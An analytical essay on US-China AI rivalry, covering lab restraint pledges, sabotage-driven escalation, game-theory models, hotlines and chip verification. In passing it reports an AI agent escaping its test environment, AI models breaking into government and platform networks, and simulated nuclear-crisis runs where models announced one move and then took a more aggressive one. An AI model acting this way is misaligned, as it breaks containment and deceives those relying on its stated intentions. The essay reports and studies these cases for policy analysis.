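Two American companies made public gestures of restraint on the same day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). No security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

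OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

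Neither company was mainly addressing Beijing, but Chinese analysts looking for evidence of American restraint could reasonably ask how much the companies had given up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

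Both assessments may be right. Six weeks could matter a lot to a company trying to stay ahead of OpenAI, while two or three days is only about 1 percent of America's seven-month lead over China. Investors did not seem to see the announcements as a heavy sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

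The 14-day wait could matter more. The AI Futures Project estimates that applying it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would delay full automation by about two months.

OpenAI's proposal requires no sacrifice from the company until other laboratories accept it. OpenAI says it has already made one sacrifice by pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But the pause followed an AI agent's escape from its test environment, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI responds to an accident than of how it would use a decisive lead.

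An aggressive company could imitate Anthropic's delay, because it would also want to protect its model weights and losing a few days would do it little harm. In Patell and Guest's terms, the delay is a sunk cost, which does not distinguish a restrained actor from an aggressive one. The reason for the delay could also alarm Beijing, because better security against thieves makes it harder for Chinese agencies to monitor or sabotage the project. This is the security dilemma again, although Anthropic has good reasons to protect its models whatever China does.

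OpenAI's limits could become much stronger evidence if governments enforced them and outsiders could check compliance. They might then work like a foreclosure guarantee, though they would still cap how far AI may exceed people rather than how far one country may get ahead of another.

The companies were also mostly responding to the fear that humans would lose control of AI. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Beijing has reason to worry about that danger, but also about an America that keeps control and uses it against China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered little comfort on the second worry, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He supports coordination with China on safety but wants to keep the export controls.

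Beijing had reacted badly to the same combination in September. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for slower AI development. It also urged Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to crack down on Chinese remote access to datacentres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). A Global Times editorial dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). When Washington did restrict remote access two months later, a suspicious reader in Beijing could easily have concluded that the company and the government were working together.

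Chinese military researchers have treated American companies' capabilities as the state's, but Beijing would have good reason not to treat a company's restraint the same way. One laboratory that races is enough to threaten China, so restraint protects China only if every leading laboratory holds back. If five such laboratories each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33 percent. Anthropic's delay does not bind its competitors or the Pentagon, which can buy from them.

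The AI Futures Project recommends a much larger step: the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. An aggressive state would find a pause of several months harder to imitate than a gesture that only cost money, because the pause would use up the lead it hoped to exploit. Like Gorbachev's tank withdrawals, a pause would reassure a rival by reducing the country's capabilities. Amodei opposes a pause because of this loss, since China might use the time to get ahead.

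## How a failed signal could lead to escalation

A government that misjudges a rival's threat could end up in a war, while ignoring a gesture of restraint may mean a lost opportunity. War could start in three main ways. Washington could dismiss a sincere Chinese threat that Beijing then carries out. Either government could mistake ordinary progress for a breakthrough and attack to stop it. Or one could carry out limited sabotage that the other takes for the start of a wider war. Each scenario depends on an assumption that may be false.

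### A real threat that Washington dismisses

Suppose Beijing privately warns that it will disable any fully automated AI research programme. American officials remember earlier warnings that China did not act on and decide that this one is a bluff. An American laboratory then automates its research, and Beijing wrecks the laboratory's datacentre. Washington has no plan for backing down because it never expected an attack, and the public demands retaliation. Beijing thinks it gave fair warning, so it sees any retaliation as fresh aggression. In 1950, American officials called a Chinese warning a bluff, and China then entered the Korean War.

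This sequence assumes that Beijing still wants to attack once its threat has failed. It made the threat in the hope of not having to attack. By the time the laboratory crosses the line, Beijing may decide that sabotage would come too late or that the United States would hit back too hard. In that case there would be no war, though China would be humiliated and the American project would continue unchecked.

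Delaney estimates a 42 percent chance of effective Chinese sabotage and a 40 percent chance that Washington would then refuse to back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 17 percent chance of a confrontation, though not every confrontation would become a war.

A warning that Washington partly believes could be more dangerous than one it dismisses. Mazarr's 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that a state could prevent an attack by reaching superintelligence before its rival strikes. A laboratory that expects sabotage within months therefore has a reason to hurry, which gives the saboteur a reason to strike sooner.

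### A false alarm about a breakthrough

Suppose Chinese analysts notice that an American company has stopped publishing research and is using far more electricity. They conclude that the company has automated its research, when it is really preparing a commercial product. Chinese leaders fear that the United States will soon be too strong to stop, so they order an attack. American officials know there was no breakthrough and see no defensive reason for the attack, so they assume the worst about China's aims.

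False alarms would be common because forbidden projects are rare, but leaders will act on a doubtful alarm only if waiting seems more dangerous than attacking. Suppose an attack always works and costs the attacker 10, including any retaliation, while failing to stop a real breakthrough costs 100. The government thinks the alarm has a 30 percent chance of being right, and it could find out for certain by waiting a month. Let w be the chance that a real breakthrough would put the rival beyond reach within that month. Attacking now costs 10, and waiting costs an average of

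0.3 × [(1 − w) × 10 + w × 100] = 3 + 27w.

Attacking at once is better if w is more than about 26 percent. If w is only 5 percent, the government should wait unless it is about 69 percent sure that the alarm is right. A leader who expects AI to advance very quickly may therefore attack on evidence that a more sceptical leader would want to check.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar pattern in RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, where someone might catch a false alarm.

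### Limited sabotage that looks like the start of a war

Suppose Chinese hackers disable the cooling at a datacentre where an American company trains its models, interrupting some of the company's work for the Pentagon. American officials can't tell where the hackers will stop, so they put forces on alert. Chinese commanders see the alert, fear a strike and prepare their own forces. Each side now has some reason to attack before the other does.

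For sabotage to set this off, the target must think that a wider attack is likely and that moving first would help. Whether it thinks so depends on what else is happening. Suppose American officials believe that limited Chinese sabotage and a Chinese attack that begins a war would both start with the same intrusion. In a calm month, they might see a 20 percent chance of the sabotage and a 1 percent chance of the attack. If they then discover the intrusion, they should put the chance of war at about 5 percent. In a crisis over Taiwan, they might already think war is as likely as limited sabotage, and after discovering the same intrusion they should put the chance of war at 50 percent.

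A saboteur could try to promise that it will go no further, but AI may make this promise harder to make. Lonergan observes that AI can deliver a punishment too quickly for anyone to halt it, and that a government may struggle to reverse decisions it has delegated to AI agents. If the target blames the wrong country, it may retaliate against a government that sent no signal.

### Why the standoff could become a hair trigger

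In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Because it is so hard to tell when a rival's project has become dangerous, each government would watch the other with near paranoia and could easily misread what it saw.

In the later essay, Mazarr contrasts this with the Cold War, when each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, so neither had to strike first to be safe. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival's project succeeds and may lose its chance if it waits too long.

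Mazarr also argues that the threat of such attacks isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This seems to conflict with the warning about a hair trigger, since a government that can't attack effectively has little reason to attack early. Both points can still be true if leaders overestimate what an attack would achieve. MAIM also requires less than the destruction of a country's whole AI industry, since sabotage that delayed one project by six months might be enough.

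Under Mazarr's proposed alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up technologically, and disperse and protect its datacentres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

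Hendrycks and Khoja expect nearly the opposite. They argue that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic because rivals could not see or stop one another's projects. Which side is right depends largely on what governments fear most. Protected datacentres would reassure a government that mainly feared sabotage of its own project, but a government might attack before the protection was finished if it mainly feared its rival's superintelligence.

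### Why there may be no second strike

In nuclear strategy, the threat of a second strike, which is retaliation by a country that has already been hit, makes countries cautious about attacking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show why a race to AGI may lack this source of caution.

In the model, two states decide when to deploy AGI. Let V be the prize for going first, I the cost of deployment, D the harm to each state if the AI escapes control, and a the chance that it stays under control. The state that deploys first can expect

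aV − (1 − a)D − I.

The state that waits gets none of the prize but suffers the same disaster if things go wrong, so it can expect −(1 − a)D. The risk of disaster appears in both expressions, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is therefore better than waiting whenever aV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose that a is 50 percent, I is 1 and D is 100. Each state would rather go first than follow if the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment is worth its risks only if the prize exceeds 102. If the prize is between 2 and 102, a state will rush to deploy AGI even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the lower threshold stays at 2 and the upper one rises to 1,002, so a greater danger enlarges the region without making either state less willing to rush.

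A nuclear standoff is different because a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive. Waiting is then worth about 0 instead of −50, and with the other numbers unchanged, a first strike is better than waiting only if the prize exceeds 102. If the rival's forces are so secure that a first strike has only a 5 percent chance of disarming them, the prize would have to exceed 1,920.

Tan assumes, without deriving it, that AGI rules out a second strike. In the model, whoever deploys a controllable AGI first dominates its rival completely. If the follower instead received 40 percent of the prize, the threshold for rushing would rise from 2 to 10, and with an equal split the advantage of going first would disappear. The follower would also still have its nuclear missiles on the day its rival deployed AGI, and these would remain a deterrent unless the AI soon found a way to neutralise them.

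The model also assumes that the rival will accelerate. If waiting created some chance that neither state would deploy, the disaster would no longer cancel out. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the states choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the risk of losing control outweighs the advantage of going first. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Martin and Kelly also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. The disagreement is more about whether the race has already gone too far for either side to stop it than about the mathematics.

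In Tan's basic game, the state that waits cannot sabotage the leader. If it could, the same payoffs would give it a strong reason to do so. In the example, it loses 50 on average by waiting, so it would gain from any attack that was sure to prevent deployment and meant losing less than 50. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* includes sabotage. In its simplest model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition even less stable.

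### When leaders would choose a preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that the chance of war is low in absolute terms. The analysis uses four variables, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025): how the balance of power is expected to shift, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would stand to lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will keep those advantages.

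In late 2026, most of these variables favour restraint. Sabotage might only delay a rival's project, and a large attack would risk nuclear war. Trump and Xi are on friendly terms, which makes conflict look avoidable. But the Qiushi essay's warning about an intelligence explosion suggests that beliefs about the balance of power may be shifting in a direction that favours escalation.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This points to an America that already has AGI attacking a Chinese project a few months behind, whereas in the usual account of MAIM, a lagging China sabotages the leading American project. One plausible reason for the finding is that a country with AGI might expect to win with few losses, while a country that is behind would have to attack a stronger rival.

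American attacks are already a subject of public debate. In 2026 the analyst Jacob Stokes wrote that if China made a surprise breakthrough, Washington should consider military strikes on the datacentres behind it, even before China had AGI. Someone in Beijing could read this as one analyst's opinion or as a hint of official plans.

Even a low risk of war in each crisis can add up over many crises. If each serious crisis carried a 2 percent risk of war, and the risks were independent, the chance of war over ten crises would be about 18 percent.

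Mazarr expects the pressure to attack to stay weak because he thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. No single moment would then force a rival to act or accept permanent defeat. According to most reports, Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. But Mazarr accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. He also suggests that the greater danger may be a series of smaller harms, such as attacks by dangerous individuals or damage that AI systems cause spontaneously.

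### How governments have responded to cyberattacks

The history of cyber conflict suggests that limited sabotage is unlikely to cause escalation. Iran did not respond with armed force when it discovered that Stuxnet had damaged its centrifuges. In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for other attacks with comparable effects. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found that cyber operations between rival states rarely led to more serious conflict. Players in their crisis games often used cyber operations to respond without escalating.

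In one exception, in May 2019, Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire. This fits the earlier example, in which the same intrusion is far more dangerous during a crisis.

The record is a less reliable guide to attacks on a superintelligence project, because most past cyberattacks did not threaten anything the victim thought its survival depended on. An American president who believed that a training run would settle the balance of power might treat losing it more like an attack on nuclear forces. The record also contains very little evidence about the higher steps of the escalation ladder, where a state would bomb datacentres instead of hacking them.

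### Can small attacks prevent bigger ones?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rational states in an uncontrolled race to superintelligence can't avoid escalation. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. MAIM is meant to give such countries less drastic options. If a racing state ignored warnings, refused to negotiate and continued after minor sabotage, its rivals would also have good evidence of its intentions before considering more severe action.

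Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) say that comparisons with nuclear deterrence are mostly unhelpful, because MAIM relies on neither retaliation nor attribution. A state racing to build advanced AI can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Sabotage also happens before a rival has won, which partly answers the worry that MAIM lacks a second strike. Proponents want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

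But a small attack prevents a bigger one only if the target recognises it as small. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to America's continuing pre-emptive efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were in open conflict, and Iran bombed Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The conflict had other causes too, but the comparison now gives little reason to expect preventive attacks to stay limited. China could do the United States far more harm than Iran can, so both governments would be more careful, but a mistake would also harm them much more.

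### Crisis games with human players

*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation from the 2010s with American and Chinese participants. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The Chinese participants were alarmed, because they thought the carrier was now well placed to attack and harder to hit. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that an attempt to reassure can fail even when both sides see exactly what happened.

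In *Intelligence Rising*, a board game about the development of AI, players represent governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Burdette and Demelash consider an attack by the laggard less likely than one by the leader. The game may exaggerate the danger, since players want to do something interesting and don't have to live with the results.

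### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models can play many more rounds than people can, and they can write down their reasoning at every turn. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models from 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

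In each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Then each announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne ranked them on a numerical scale that the players couldn't see. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

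The models did what they had announced about 70 percent of the time. Gemini managed only 50 percent. Claude's reliability depended on the stakes.

| Severity of Claude's action | As announced | Milder than announced | More aggressive than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Medium | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

A rival that learned to trust Claude on minor matters would have been badly misled on serious ones. Payne found that opponents did not adjust to this, even though they had a record of Claude's earlier moves.

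In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 repeatedly announced more severe actions than it took. On the last turn before a deadline, Gemini cited this history, dismissed GPT-5.2's threat and predicted a purely conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign against military targets, and the accident rule turned it into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's only other all-out war also resulted from an accident, but Gemini chose one deliberately.

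Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which included both threats and the use of weapons. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. A government might similarly attack because it thinks it is about to lose its chance to stop a rival. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

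Payne also concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, both sides found each other highly credible, and one had won by the seventh turn. But two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and played for 40 turns. One game per model is too few to show whether credibility speeds up a conflict.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players behaved much more cautiously at first. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute, and the players set their own goals. They avoided war but staged some nuclear demonstrations. After Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, they again avoided war and staged no demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

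League and Dawson suspect that the goals of a game may cause escalation more than the models' dispositions do. They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu as Payne's did, and League and Dawson say they can't tell which difference mattered.

These simulations can show how a misunderstanding might unfold and which details of a crisis deserve attention, but not how often governments would make the same choices, because a language model has no country to lose, no generals who might object and no experience of war. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed.

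How the models behave would matter directly if officials consulted them during a real crisis, and League and Dawson think AI is increasingly likely to inform national security decisions at every level. An official who told a model that only days remained to stop a rival, or that the dispute had to end on American terms, might get much more aggressive advice than one who described the same facts without a deadline or a goal.

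## Hotlines, official dialogues and verification

Limited sabotage is most dangerous in the first hours, when the target doesn't know who acted or whether more is coming. A hotline lets one government send another a fast, private message during those hours. In October 2020, General Milley called his Chinese counterpart directly to tell him that no American attack was coming.

A hotline can't make the other side believe the message. A government would say "we did not attack your datacentre" whether or not it was true, so the denial isn't evidence of innocence, however secure the line is. A private call also informs only the few people on it, while a public announcement reaches a wide audience whose members know that others have heard it too.

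Timing can make an alert more convincing. Imagine that an American laboratory's AI agent has broken into a Chinese company's network, and that Beijing would think an accident and a deliberate operation equally likely. After an accident, Washington has a 60 percent chance of sending an alert before the Chinese notice anything. After a deliberate operation the chance is only 5 percent, because the alert would expose the operation. An early alert therefore makes an accident

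0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05),

or about 92 percent likely. If Washington explains itself only after Beijing complains, the explanation is worth much less. An innocent government would always call the break-in an accident, but if a guilty one would do so 90 percent of the time, Beijing should raise its estimate only from 50 to 53 percent.

The drawback is that silence becomes suspicious. With the same numbers, Beijing should put the chance of a deliberate operation at 70 percent if no early alert arrives. Without a channel, it would not have expected an alert and would have stayed at 50 percent. A channel that both governments expect to work could therefore do harm if it is slow or badly staffed.

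### Calls that nobody answered

Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials couldn't get through to their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew many Chinese commanders, but for hours Chinese officials did not take or return his calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States said in a letter that it was very sorry for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

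The two defence ministries opened a direct telephone link in 2008, but this did not guarantee that they would talk in a crisis. On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing refused.

China's defence ministry said that the shootdown was irresponsible and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Chinese officials also object more generally that a reliable hotline would make it safer for the United States to continue its surveillance near their coast, which they see as the cause of most dangerous encounters. Li Shangfu, Wei's successor, said in June 2023 that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away.

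A third reason, which has less to do with the United States, is that Chinese officials can rarely speak for their government before its leaders have settled on a position. In 2001 those leaders were still relying on their own military's account, which blamed the American pilot. Clear procedures might help with this, for example by letting a duty officer confirm basic facts without discussing blame. They would not help with the other two reasons, which led Beijing to choose not to talk.

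In 2001 and 2023 Beijing thought that it was the injured party and that Washington wanted a favour. Beijing would have an obvious reason to answer a call from Washington warning that an American AI agent was loose in Chinese networks, but it might well again leave unanswered a call accusing it of sabotaging a laboratory. An incident channel is therefore likely to work better for accidents than for the deliberate attacks on which MAIM relies.

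### The talks from Geneva to Beijing

The first official talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American delegates raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese delegates protested against American restrictions on the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow and neither side could verify it, but both governments published it, so each could be sure that the other had publicly accepted the same principle.

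The results of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 were less clear. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but doesn't mention AI. Yet Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two governments agreed at the summit to new AI safety talks. According to Lim and Kok, the presidents discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it.

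Beijing had recently become more interested. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute traces the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Chinese officials first dismissed it as American hype or a pretext for restricting access, then began to worry that American companies would keep such models from China while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed to them. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication, though China also hopes to leap ahead by adopting AI agents quickly.

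### The American and Chinese texts of September

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September 2026. He suggested that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent described it as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing most wants to discuss them. Beijing did not respond publicly at first, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned only that the teams had discussed AI.

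Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel. The White House published the American version of the announcement in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American version and the one from China's State Council.

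| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

The US and Chinese sentences match almost word for word apart from their names for AI, which suggests that negotiators agreed on a single draft and each side then used its own term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", its own name for AI in general. The Chinese text does not support this claim, because it uses only "AI", as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

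So the difference is probably a choice of name, but it could still cause trouble. Bessent has talked about the dialogue mainly in connection with advanced models. If criminals used a cheap, ordinary model to shut down a port, the Chinese text would plainly cover the attack, but an American official who wanted to avoid the subject could argue that the model was not SI. A later administration might also drop Trump's vocabulary and read "super intelligence" in its usual sense, and the channel would then cover almost nothing that exists today.

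The larger gap is that neither text defines "incident". Even if both texts had used "AI", the two governments would not know which events they had promised to report.

China announced a second arrangement. Its foreign ministry said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, but gave few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). If an AI system in a military network caused an accident, officials might first have to decide which of the two channels to use.

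### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in their hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed how to define them. On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

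Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

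A promise covering "any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target and a missile-defence system's split-second reaction, which a promise covering only "major" operations would not. A human could also be "involved" either by approving each strike or by switching on an automatic system the week before. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

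Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't confirm Bessent's description. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to cooperate against AI security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. Xi's remark is consistent with Bessent's description, since keeping all AI under human control would presumably include military AI. But the remark expresses a general aim rather than a commitment about weapons, and Xinhua attributes it to Xi alone. The Lima statement is stronger evidence of agreement because both governments published the same words.

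Xinhua also says, in the same report, that Xi spoke of "artificial intelligence" and Trump of "super intelligence." Beijing seems content to translate Trump's term when reporting his remarks, without adopting it.

If Bessent's version is right, the agreement could matter for deterrence by sabotage. A human would have to approve a large cyberattack on a datacentre, so a government would find it harder to blame one on an automated system. An official would also have to consider whether the attack was an accident before retaliating. But the two governments would first have to agree that such an attack was a major military action, and neither could see who had given the other side's order.

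### Who would answer and what would trigger an alert

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the governments had still not announced a separate date. Neither Bessent's remarks after the summit nor Xinhua's account mentions a separate session. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange.

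Neither government has said who will staff the incident channel, what will trigger an alert or what the recipient should do next. The officials who negotiated it deal mainly with trade and finance. If they also run it, they will need a quick way to reach the cyber agencies and military commanders who would decide whether an intrusion was an attack.

Three events from 2026 show how hard it may be to set a threshold. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Beijing would certainly have wanted to hear about either if the target had been Chinese, but officials could argue over whether the first was a national security event. In the third, AI models found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Nobody had attacked anything, so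 it may not count as an incident, yet China had at least as much reason to want a warning. Washington would have been reluctant to give one because it could have helped Chinese hackers.

Companies will usually learn of an incident before their governments do. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks the plan is missing the private sector. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives AI developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days is far too long for a hotline, because early alerts are the most convincing and a government that relied on such reports could rarely send them.

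Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who is more hopeful, told the same reporters that the channel requires the two countries only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts early in a crisis. This seems right for accidents. The governments could put all three in place within months, but as far as the public record shows, they have agreed on none.

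### Evidence that does not rest on trust

Verification means checking the other side's promise against evidence it can't easily fake. In AI, chips are the easiest thing to check, because training an advanced model takes thousands of them and only a few companies can make the best ones.

An inspector can count the chips in a datacentre and compare the total with manufacturers' sales records. A trusted server can also check roughly where a chip is remotely, by sending it a coded message to which only that chip can reply correctly and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm in this way that a chip sold to a Malaysian company had not gone to mainland China. In 2025 Nvidia developed location software that uses such delays.

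Satellites can't show what the computers in a datacentre are doing. To find out, inspectors need access to the chips or to the people who use them.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to check whether AI training follows agreed rules. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would later pick some chips at random and ask the developer for training records that explain the fingerprints and show that the training was permitted. They could check the records by repeating short stretches of the training. The fingerprints don't reveal the model, so the developer could keep it secret.

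Inspectors can detect a large secret project by checking a small random sample of chips. If a developer has declared a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden project, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that the project uses. If the project uses only 1,000 chips, the chance drops to 26 percent. If the project runs only on chips hidden from the inspectors, checking the declared ones will never reveal it. Random checks therefore depend on a nearly complete count of chips, which is difficult after years of smuggling.

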